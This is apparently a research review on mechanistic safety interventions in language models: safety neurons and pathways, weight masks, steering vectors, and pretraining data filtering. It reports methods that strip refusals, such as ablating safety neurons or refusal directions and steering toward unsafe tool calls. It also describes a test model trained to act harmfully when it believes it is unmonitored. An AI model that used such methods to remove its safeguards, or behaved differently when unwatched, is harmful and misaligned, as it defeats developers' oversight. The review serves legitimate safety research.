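Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of two Llama 2 chat models that make them refuse harmful requests. They scored each weight's importance for refusals and for ordinary tasks, and found that about 3% of the weights ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They call these safety-critical neurons, although each is a single weight. Such concentration makes alignment fragile, because damage to a small part of a model can undo it.

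They also trained a probe on each attention head. More than half of the probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy, but refusals did not depend mainly on the heads with the best probes. Many parts of a model presumably need to represent what a request is about, whether or not they influence the decision to refuse. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) reports a similar division between early layers, which detect whether a prompt is harmful, and a sparse set of neurons in the final layer, which acts as a gate between answering and refusing. A developer who uses a probe to decide where to edit may therefore pick a part that detects harm but has little effect on the answer.

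When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights during later fine-tuning, refusals persisted only through very small amounts of training. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, studied neurons in the usual sense to find out why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages such as Bengali and Swahili than in English. For each language, they took the neurons most important for refusals and dropped those that also ranked high on harmless requests. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways if the neurons tended to be active together on harmful requests or if changing one changed the other.

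To test the pathways, the researchers replaced the activations in them with their averages for harmless requests. Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful responses in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 82.7%. The same change to equally large random pathways gave 32.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 31.4% to 60.3%, compared with 34.3% for random pathways.

Each language's pathway shares some neurons with the English one. Disrupting only these shared neurons raised the rate to 52.7% in Llama and 91.7% in Qwen. The Qwen rate is higher than when the whole pathway was disrupted, so the effects of these neurons don't simply add up.

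Miao and colleagues then used English as a guide to improve refusals in other languages, training only the weights in the pathways, under 1% of the total. Averaged over five languages, harmful responses from Gemma-2-9B fell from 3.8% to 0.2% on one test and from 12.3% to 2.3% on another. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered these rates only to 2.9% and 11.2%. An existing method that targets individual safety neurons lowered them to 1.0% and 3.3%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the links between neurons.

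### Spreading refusal over more of the network

If refusal depends on too few neurons, a developer could train more neurons to produce it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) do this with a method called ABS-Align in *Addition by Subtraction*. They rank safety neurons by comparing activations on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Then they fine-tune the model on pairs of better and worse responses while switching off the safety neurons in stages, starting with the most important, so that the rest of the network must learn to refuse without them. At the end, they switch the safety neurons back on.

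They tested four small open models. In the table, the score for attacks on safety neurons runs from 0 (no useful harmful content) to 1. Reworded requests use ten kinds of disguise, such as role play or an appeal to authority.

| Model | Attack on safety neurons, before → after | Reworded harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
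| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The models improved on reworded requests even though the training included no such disguises. They also became harder to attack through a refusal direction, with Gemma's score falling from 0.80 to 0.08. Accuracy on general tests mostly changed by less than four points, but it rose by 9 to 14 points on a test of truthfulness.

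To see whether the choice of neurons mattered, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repeated the procedure on Gemma with random neurons. The score under attack fell from 0.71 to 0.50, about the same as with no neurons switched off (0.52). The full method lowered it to 0.23. Ordinary preference training therefore accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and switching off the right neurons accounts for the rest. Switching them off gradually also helped, since switching them all off at the start gave 0.38.

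The refusal rates for harmless requests may look better than they should, because the training data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let an attacker search for three times as many neurons, which raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. For open models, a larger gap is that they did not consider attackers who fine-tune the model.

### Masks that cut out harmful answers

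A developer can also look for the weights that help a model write harmful answers, and set those to zero. The list of weights to remove is called a mask. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, computed one for finished models by scoring each weight w on examples of harmful responses:

score = w × (gradient of the error for w)

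If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero should raise the error by about 0.1 and make the response less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those important for ordinary tasks.

Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful responses in three models with 8 to 32 billion weights by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model. When they also disabled refusal, the reduction held, and the model often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Removing random weights of similar size or the next weights in the ranking did not have this effect. The models largely kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance.

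The masks generalized well across topics. A mask made from examples about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area starts behaving badly in general. Removing a small set of weights before the fine-tuning reduced the general misbehaviour, and the model still learned the narrow task.

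Their method suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and adversarial fine-tuning largely restored the harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from other abilities. Masks may therefore suit dispositions better than knowledge, at least in models that have already had safety training. In models without it, the weights for harmful answers were much harder to separate from the rest. Data filtering has shown nearly the opposite pattern, working better on precise biology knowledge than on toxicity.

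### Whether a group of neurons is unique

Comparing the effect of removing a group of neurons with that of removing random ones can show that the group matters, but other groups might serve the same function. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, discusses an example from Goodfire, an interpretability company. A model with 32 billion weights answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

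Yavuz ran similar experiments on smaller models, but did not test those 18 neurons. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of them. Each test replaced the subset's activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"), to see whether the model would now prefer that step's answer ("Simba").

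| Model | Answers changed by 12 chosen neurons | By 12 random neurons | Of those, changed by either of two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Separate subsets that each changed the answer were more common when the original answer had led by a small margin (13 of 15 cases) than by a large one (4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large margins after seeing some of the data.

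The groups transferred well to other wordings of the same question. Their effect was 152% to 189% of the original lead on their own question, where 100% is enough to erase the lead, but only 9% to 18% on different questions. Removing such a group might therefore let a developer block one fact in many wordings without affecting related facts.

In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. The neurons were active at nearly the same level whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant the model relied on, not information about any particular capital.

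This is a good reason to replace activations with values from comparable inputs as well as testing random neurons. Miao and colleagues did something close to this by inserting averages from harmless requests, so their result is more convincing than if they had only zeroed activations. Yavuz's models are small, with at most 1.7 billion weights, and each question had only one random group for comparison.

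### Reading neurons and weights directly

All these methods depend on knowing what a component responds to. Many researchers find this out by training a second model on the activations, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, argues that reading neurons directly also has advantages: it needs no second trained model, researchers can test a reading by removing the neurons it identifies, and others can repeat the reading on a later version of the same model. The usual objections are that neurons respond to several concepts, that lists of important neurons depend on arbitrary thresholds, and that the readings have not carried over from one study to the next.

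Wilam tries to fix the last two problems with careful measurement. For a piece of Python such as a "for" loop, the method generates one set of prompts containing the loop and another that uses the word "for" in a different role, such as in a comment. It converts each activation x into z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread of the neuron's activations on ordinary code, then subtracts the second set's average z from the first's. A result of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is 2σ₀ higher for the loop than for the word in a different role. Repeating the measurement with new prompts shows how much of the result is noise.

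Wilam applied this to OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code. Changing the mix of surrounding code shifted the typical reading by 2.34 times the noise. Lists of safety neurons may depend just as much on which harmful prompts the researchers used, but nobody has yet measured them this way.

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that the model needs as few as possible for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that pieces in attention layers typically span several heads, so editing one head would change only part of a mechanism. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposed only what a 12-block model needs to complete two common code abbreviations, "np" for numpy and "pd" for pandas. It found 248 pieces, about five per matrix, and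 used them to erase both completions.

Two abbreviations are a very small target compared with a dangerous capability, and an edit aimed at a larger target could easily affect other behaviour too. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method deletes the pieces behind a chosen set of features, reruns the model on a million tokens of general text, and calculates how much of the resulting change falls on those features. It then expresses the result as a ratio to that of a random edit. A ratio of 1 means the chosen edit was no more precise than the random one.

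## Benchmarks of steering along directions

Several research groups have compared steering methods on shared tasks. Their results show how well directions work as the unit of intervention and what else changes when a developer steers along them.

### How to make a steering vector

As in the earlier sycophancy example, the usual steering vector is a difference between two averages of a layer's activations:

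w = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The developer scales w to length 1, then replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αw, where a positive strength α adds the trait and a negative α removes it.

Suppose the sycophantic responses give the two-dimensional vectors (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5), and the others give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8).

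The layer and the strength need more searching. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) chose the layer where a probe best predicted the behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tried layers between about a quarter and four fifths of the way through the model. Steering too weakly does nothing and steering too strongly ruins the text, so both papers also set limits on damage. *PRISM* accepted only strengths that lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by at most five points, and *SteeringSafety* rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

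The averages pick up anything that differs between the two sets of examples. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) argues that a few tokens dominate these averages and that weak examples add noise. Its method weights each example by an influence score, an estimate of how much the example contributes to the model's representation of the concept. This reduced toxic text and increased truthfulness more than earlier methods of the same family did.

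### Ablation and conditional steering

Addition pushes every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation, the projection described earlier, sets each activation's component along w to zero.

However, a component of zero may be unusual for the model. In the example, the responses without sycophancy have an average component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 units. Affine ablation sets the component to this average, so (5, 5) becomes (1.64, 0.52) instead of (0.8, −0.6).

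Methods also differ in where and when they act. One method that Siu and colleagues tested ablates the direction at every layer, a change that a developer could write into the weights. Another adds a vector at a single layer, and only at tokens after the user's instruction. Conditional steering compares the prompt's activations with a second vector, which might represent harmful requests, and steers only if the cosine similarity between them exceeds a threshold.

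### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer could also tell the model what to do in a prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each concept, they had 72 responses that expressed it and 72 that didn't. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and used each method to try to work the concept into its answers.

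Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, on relevance to the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, chose the strength that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. They also measured how well most methods detect a concept, as the probability that the method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it.

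| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the difference-in-means score hardly changed.

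The table doesn't show that weights are a better unit than directions. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it beat LoRA by training a small change to the activations and leaving the weights frozen. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction to detect and produce the concept, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. How a developer finds the direction seems to matter a great deal. Training the direction doesn't guarantee a high score, though, because a plain vector that they trained on the same responses scored only 0.026.

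Two features of the data may have lowered some methods' scores. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained the concept and Gemma wrote the others, so the difference in means may partly reflect the two models' styles. The sparse autoencoders depended on automatic labels for their features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to choose and label the features, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark.

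*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It used pairs of responses that one model gave to the same instruction, which removes the difference in style. It also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attacks.

Some newer steering methods make a model express a concept more strongly than prompting does. A-PSR, which trains a direction together with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token, raised the concept score of the larger Gemma by 1.30 points out of 2. But every steering method that beat prompting on the concept also had larger side effects on average. This average weights eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

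These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can be made to mention something. Removing a bad trait is harder, and a user can more easily argue a model out of following a prompt than out of the effect of a steering vector.

### Side effects

Siu and colleagues studied how steering one kind of safety behaviour changes others. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop the models refusing harmful requests, reduce one of two kinds of hallucination (statements that contradict the given text, or that nothing supports), or reduce one of two kinds of demographic bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety.

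Steering worked best for removing refusals. The two methods that ablate a difference in means closed more than half of the gap to complete compliance in Llama and Qwen. Steering against bias closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, perhaps because the models already scored well. Results for hallucination varied a lot between models.

Siu and colleagues measured side effects as the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target, so a change of 10 points on one dataset and none on three others would count as 5. Average side effects on reasoning stayed below 2 points. Scores for social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking, changed most, falling by up to 76%. Removing refusals made the models up to 26% worse at judging simple moral dilemmas. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right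 in one case and 28% to the left in another.

Many of the worst figures come from removing a safeguard, so they are weak evidence about the side effects of strengthening one. Siu and colleagues didn't test that, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything. Steering for a good purpose also had harmful side effects. When they steered Llama to avoid contradicting its source text, the model started complying with some harmful requests, agreed more often with toxic statements and made worse moral judgements. This happened even with conditional steering.

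Conditional steering did help in other cases. Without the limit on changed predictions, steering against refusal or hallucination had a larger effect, but the side effects often more than doubled. Replacing the limit with a condition preserved the larger effect for refusal and kept side effects close to those of the limited version. The condition worked badly for bias because questions about bias resemble ordinary instructions, so it triggered the steering too often.

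Superposition is a plausible explanation for these side effects, since pushing activations along one of many overlapping directions also moves them slightly along the others. Siu and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. If it is right, side effects will depend on how concepts are arranged in each model, so developers would have to measure them again for every model.

Yang and colleagues found that side effects also grow on unfamiliar inputs. They applied vectors and other interventions made for English to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes on the smaller Gemma, in points out of 2.

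| Method | Gain in concept, English → other languages | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The answers lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency as in English, but a developer who checked only whether the concept still appeared would conclude that the difference in means transfers perfectly.

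### Steering tool calls

Many models can call tools by writing commands for other software, such as to send a message or change a record. A model sometimes refuses a request in words but issues the harmful command anyway. Bonás and colleagues tested whether steering changes these commands.

In one of their scenarios, a user asks the model to exclude job candidates who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. A response counts as unsafe if it contains a valid call that advances the harmful request, whatever the text around it says. Bonás and colleagues sampled four responses to each request and used the unsafe share z as a weight:

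d = average of (z − mean z) × activation, scaled to length 1

If the mean share is 0.25, a request with two unsafe responses out of four gets a weight of +0.25, and a request with no unsafe responses gets −0.25. When every z is 0 or 1, this formula gives the same direction as the difference in means.

They built the direction from 35 scenarios and tested it on 40 others, with five languages and four samples for each. They added the direction when the system instructions told the model to refuse harmful requests, to see whether it could override those instructions, and subtracted it when the instructions didn't mention refusal.

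| Model | Unsafe responses when adding d | Unsafe responses when subtracting d |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% → 76.5% | not tested |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.9% → 9.1% | 20.6% → 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% → 73.3% | 69.5% → 42.8% |

Accuracy on 914 harmless tool tasks fell by at most 2.8 points. Without the instruction, Qwen made too few unsafe calls for Bonás and colleagues to choose a subtraction strength.

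The directions transferred to other languages and models, but unevenly. Subtracting a direction built from one language lowered Llama's unsafe rate by 44 points in that language and by 20 points on average in the others. Bonás and colleagues also learned a linear map between the activations of a small and a large model, using only harmless inputs, and used it to transfer the direction between them. This lowered the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-70B from 48.4% to 13.0%.

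They also found a way to build directions for models that seldom misbehave. A copy of Qwen compressed to 4 bits per weight gave twice as many unsafe responses as the original, and labels from such copies produced nearly the same directions as labels from the original models. Steering with one of these directions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate from 59.5% to 41.5% on a separate benchmark where the tools actually ran in simulated environments.

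The sizes of these effects depend on which judge is used to label responses unsafe, and all the judges were language models. For Llama-3.1-70B, two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the responses that contained a candidate call, and the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points across judges.

### Control directions

Steering, like editing neurons, needs controls because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model does. Bonás and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pushes of the same length along other directions at the same layer. They computed one direction with their own formula after shuffling the labels between groups of scenarios, which breaks the link between activations and unsafe behaviour. They computed another with the same formula but counted any tool call, not only unsafe ones. They also tried the probe's weights and three random directions.

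| Direction, in Llama-3.1-8B | Change in unsafe rate when added (points) | When subtracted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | +19.7 | −26.5 |
| Any tool call | +22.2 | −28.1 |
| Shuffled labels | −27.5 | +0.8 |
| Probe | −9.9 | +1.4 |
| Three random directions | −15.2 to −10.3 | −3.7 to +2.7 |

Adding the shuffled direction, whose label is meaningless, lowered the unsafe rate by 27.5 points. That is about three quarters of the 37.0-point reduction from subtracting the real direction under the same instructions. The shuffled direction lowered accuracy on harmless tool tasks by only 2.1 points, which would have been within the limit on damage. A researcher who had tried only this direction could have reported a large gain in safety with almost no loss of accuracy.

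One likely reason is that the shuffled direction is still a weighted sum of real activations. These vary most along a few directions, such as those for topic or language, and a sum with arbitrary weights tends to point partly along them. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to them, which would explain why shuffled labels are the stricter control. In Llama-3.1-70B, adding the shuffled direction raised the unsafe rate by 46.5 points and adding the real direction raised it by 27.5, while random directions changed it by at most 1.6.

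Bonás and colleagues subtracted the directions from Llama-3.1-8B, and their controls support a real effect, because neither the shuffled labels nor the random vectors came close to −26.5 points. But they shuffled the labels only once. A better test would shuffle them many times and measure how often a shuffled direction does as well as the real one.

In all three smaller models, the direction for any tool call has a cosine above 0.99 with the direction for unsafe calls, so the method can't tell the two apart. Bonás and colleagues built both from harmful requests, where most calls are presumably unsafe. The direction may therefore represent acting on a request rather than declining it, and not a judgement of harm. It doesn't control tool use in general, since Llama still called tools on nearly all the harmless tasks.

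Controls can also look safe because they impair the model's ability to use tools. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering along random directions produced almost no unsafe calls, but accuracy on harmless tool tasks fell by 11 to 19 points. An unsafe-call rate is therefore of little use without a measure of the model's ordinary ability.

### Directions that detect a trait without changing it

The probe in AxBench detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Bonás and colleagues found the same with tool calls. In Ministral-3-8B, a probe separated unsafe responses from others with a balanced accuracy of 85%, but steering the activations along the probe's weights changed the unsafe rate by less than half a percentage point in either setting. Steering along their own direction, at the same layer and with a vector of the same length, changed the rate by about 6 points.

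For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and random noise adds the same amount n to both coordinates. Texts with the concept give (1 + n, n) and the others give (n, n). The best probe has direction (1, −1). It subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes. Steering along (1, −1) also shifts the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect and later layers may use for something else.

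Even steering along the difference in means can fail. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion weights, on 500 trivia questions. Probes could tell wrong answers from right ones somewhat better than chance, scoring between 0.58 and 0.73 on the scale AxBench uses for detection. Roy and colleagues then steered each model along the difference between its average activations for wrong and right answers, at six strengths in both directions. No wrong answer became right in any model.

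The simplest explanation is that a direction can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The smallest models got fewer than 14% of the questions right, and making them more "truthful" can at best lead them to say they don't know, which didn't qualify as a correction in the test. Siu and colleagues measured how often answers were free of hallucinations, and found large improvements in Llama-3.1-8B with two steering methods, but almost none in Gemma and Qwen for the same kind of hallucination.

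The experiment by Roy and colleagues was also narrow, because they steered at only one layer and one token, just before the answer began. A rate of exactly zero is a little surprising, since steering strong enough to change many answers should make a few of them right by luck. Without a count of how many answers changed at all, we can't rule out that the steering was too weak.

Still, the combined evidence is strong enough that developers shouldn't assume they can steer a model along a direction just because they can read a property from it. The model may represent the property without using it to choose its answer, as with the attention heads that recognised harmful requests but had little influence on refusals. Or the property may sum up many causes, such as all the facts a model is missing, that steering along one direction can't fix. Detection can be useful by itself, for instance to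 make the model look something up before it answers. But Roy and colleagues found that the probability the model gave its own answer was a better guide for this than the probe in all five models with 410 million weights or more. The probe did have the advantage of working before the model had written anything.

### Vectors made from a single example

Finding a steering vector by averaging requires many examples of the bad behaviour, and a developer may have none if a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is watching. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that uses gradients on one prompt to find the vector that makes a chosen answer as likely, or as unlikely, as possible.

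The researchers tested the method on a model that others had trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it, and harmless ones otherwise. They fitted each vector to a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action in 93.4% of the test cases where it had behaved well. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action in 83.4% of the cases where it had behaved badly. An earlier attempt used average differences, also computed only from prompts with good behaviour. It failed because adding and subtracting the vector both led to harmful choices.

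This result is impressive for one example, but it comes from the best of several vectors, one model and a choice between two fixed answers. Vector quality varied widely. Of 24 vectors meant to stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing, the best led to harmful answers to 96.9% of requests, but only three exceeded 70%. The researchers had more success when they checked a vector on a few other prompts before the final test. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B, adjusted this way, reached 93.1%.

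The experiment supports the best argument for steering over prompting: a model that deceives its developers may ignore an instruction to be honest. Nobody has shown that such a vector works on a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it, and the model in the test followed a simple rule that may be unusually easy to reverse. The argument is weaker for ordinary goals. A group at Google DeepMind found that vectors fitted to Gemini 1.5 no longer did better than prompts on questions about common misconceptions.

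### Cost and adjustability

Bonás and colleagues trained a steering vector and a LoRA adapter to increase unsafe calls by Qwen3.5-9B. The steering vector had 4,096 numbers and took up 16 kilobytes, while the adapter had 43 million numbers and took up 165 megabytes. Steering raised the unsafe rate to 78% and LoRA to about 61%, but accuracy on harmless tool tasks fell by 2.4 points with steering and rose by about 1 point with LoRA.

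Steering saves less labour than one would expect from the file sizes. LoRA training took about 16 minutes on one processor, whereas choosing the steering strengths required generating 11,990 responses for each of the smaller models. A developer who skips this search doesn't know how the vector affects the rest of the model.

Steering has a clearer advantage when a company wants to adjust an intervention later. The company can turn a vector off at once and restore the original model exactly, use it for only some customers, or lower its strength after complaints that the model refuses too much. A prompt has no strength setting, and changing a fine-tuned model would usually require another training run. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities outside the target, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain, so low strengths are worth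 trying. If the weights are public, users can also change the strength themselves.

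## Models trained from scratch on filtered data or with removable modules

Researchers can measure what a body of text contributes to a model by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes it. Steering and editing don't allow this comparison because they start from a single finished model. But training from scratch takes a lot of compute. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that one model with 6.9 billion weights takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Because of these compute demands, several teams trained their largest models only once.

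### Filtering documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructive and specialised material. The models had the same design but differed in how much biology the researchers had filtered out of the training data. The full filter has two stages.

1. Software searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". A language model drew up the list from 24,453 documents on biology close to weapons research. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the corpus without further checks.
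2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates whether each one really contains the unwanted knowledge.

About 92% of the documents passed the word-list filter, so the slower classifier checked only the rest. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

In the main corpus, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything that the word list flagged, or 8.42% of the documents. They preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. They used the classifier for the final decision only in the last 50 billion tokens of one version, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. To match the unfiltered model's total number of training tokens, they trained the filtered models twice on a little of the remaining text.

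The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that present each answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that turns the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction while keeping those for harmless text the same. Neither method lowered scores much on other tests, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss from filtering on the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered text or on tests of common sense and reading.

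On this evidence alone, a developer might choose circuit breaking, which needs no new model. The main argument for filtering is that filtered models lasted more than ten times as long under further training as models with circuit breaking.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt included the abstract, so the two methods complement each other.

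How much the gap matters depends on where the missing text can be found. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a paper with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. They also suggest that a company that runs its own model could make use of the gap by giving trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withholding it from everyone else.

They also tried replacing true biology with false biology. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 documents to include errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the results to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The false texts still had the vocabulary and style of biology, which may have helped the models guess.

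### Labelling errors

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) quotes a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier.

To illustrate what these figures imply, suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. (The 1% is invented, and the example does not reconstruct the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, where the word list made most of the decisions.)

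- The filter catches 98% of 10,000, or 9,800 documents, and misses 200.
- These 9,800 are 44% of everything it flags, so it flags 9,800 / 0.44 ≈ 22,270 documents.
- About 12,470 of the removed documents are therefore harmless.

Precision also falls when hazardous documents are rarer. If only 1,000 of the million documents were hazardous and the filter made errors at the same rates, it would catch 980 of them and remove about 12,590 harmless ones, for a precision of 7%.

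Corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents. A filter that misses 200 documents per million would miss 40,000 in a corpus of 200 million, more than the whole collection from which O'Brien and colleagues made their word list. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted text in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a filter with a fixed recall becomes less adequate as corpora grow. The developer can raise recall by flagging more documents, but this also removes more harmless text.

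### Filtering tokens

Hazardous passages often sit inside harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of an article about growing vegetables without soil that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter must keep or remove the whole article, so Rathi and Radford filtered out single tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

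They tried two versions. Take the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", and suppose the filter flags "insert the catheter".

- **Loss masking** leaves the words in place, but the software ignores the model's error in predicting them. The model still reads them when it predicts "before lunch", and may learn something about them that way.
- **Removal** also replaces the flagged words with a placeholder, so the model never receives them. The cost is that the rest of the sentence makes less sense.

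Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, and Rathi and Radford used directions to choose which tokens to label. They selected 600 directions with descriptions about medicine from a sparse autoencoder for a model with 9 billion weights. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these directions were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the directions was active at all, to capture whole phrases like "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Labelling an entire corpus this way would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a classifier with 224 million weights.

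An experiment compared the two kinds of filter on models with 521 million weights, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained with the token filter consistently lost less knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford measure the effect as a slowdown. A filtered model has a 100-fold slowdown if it predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the computation. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

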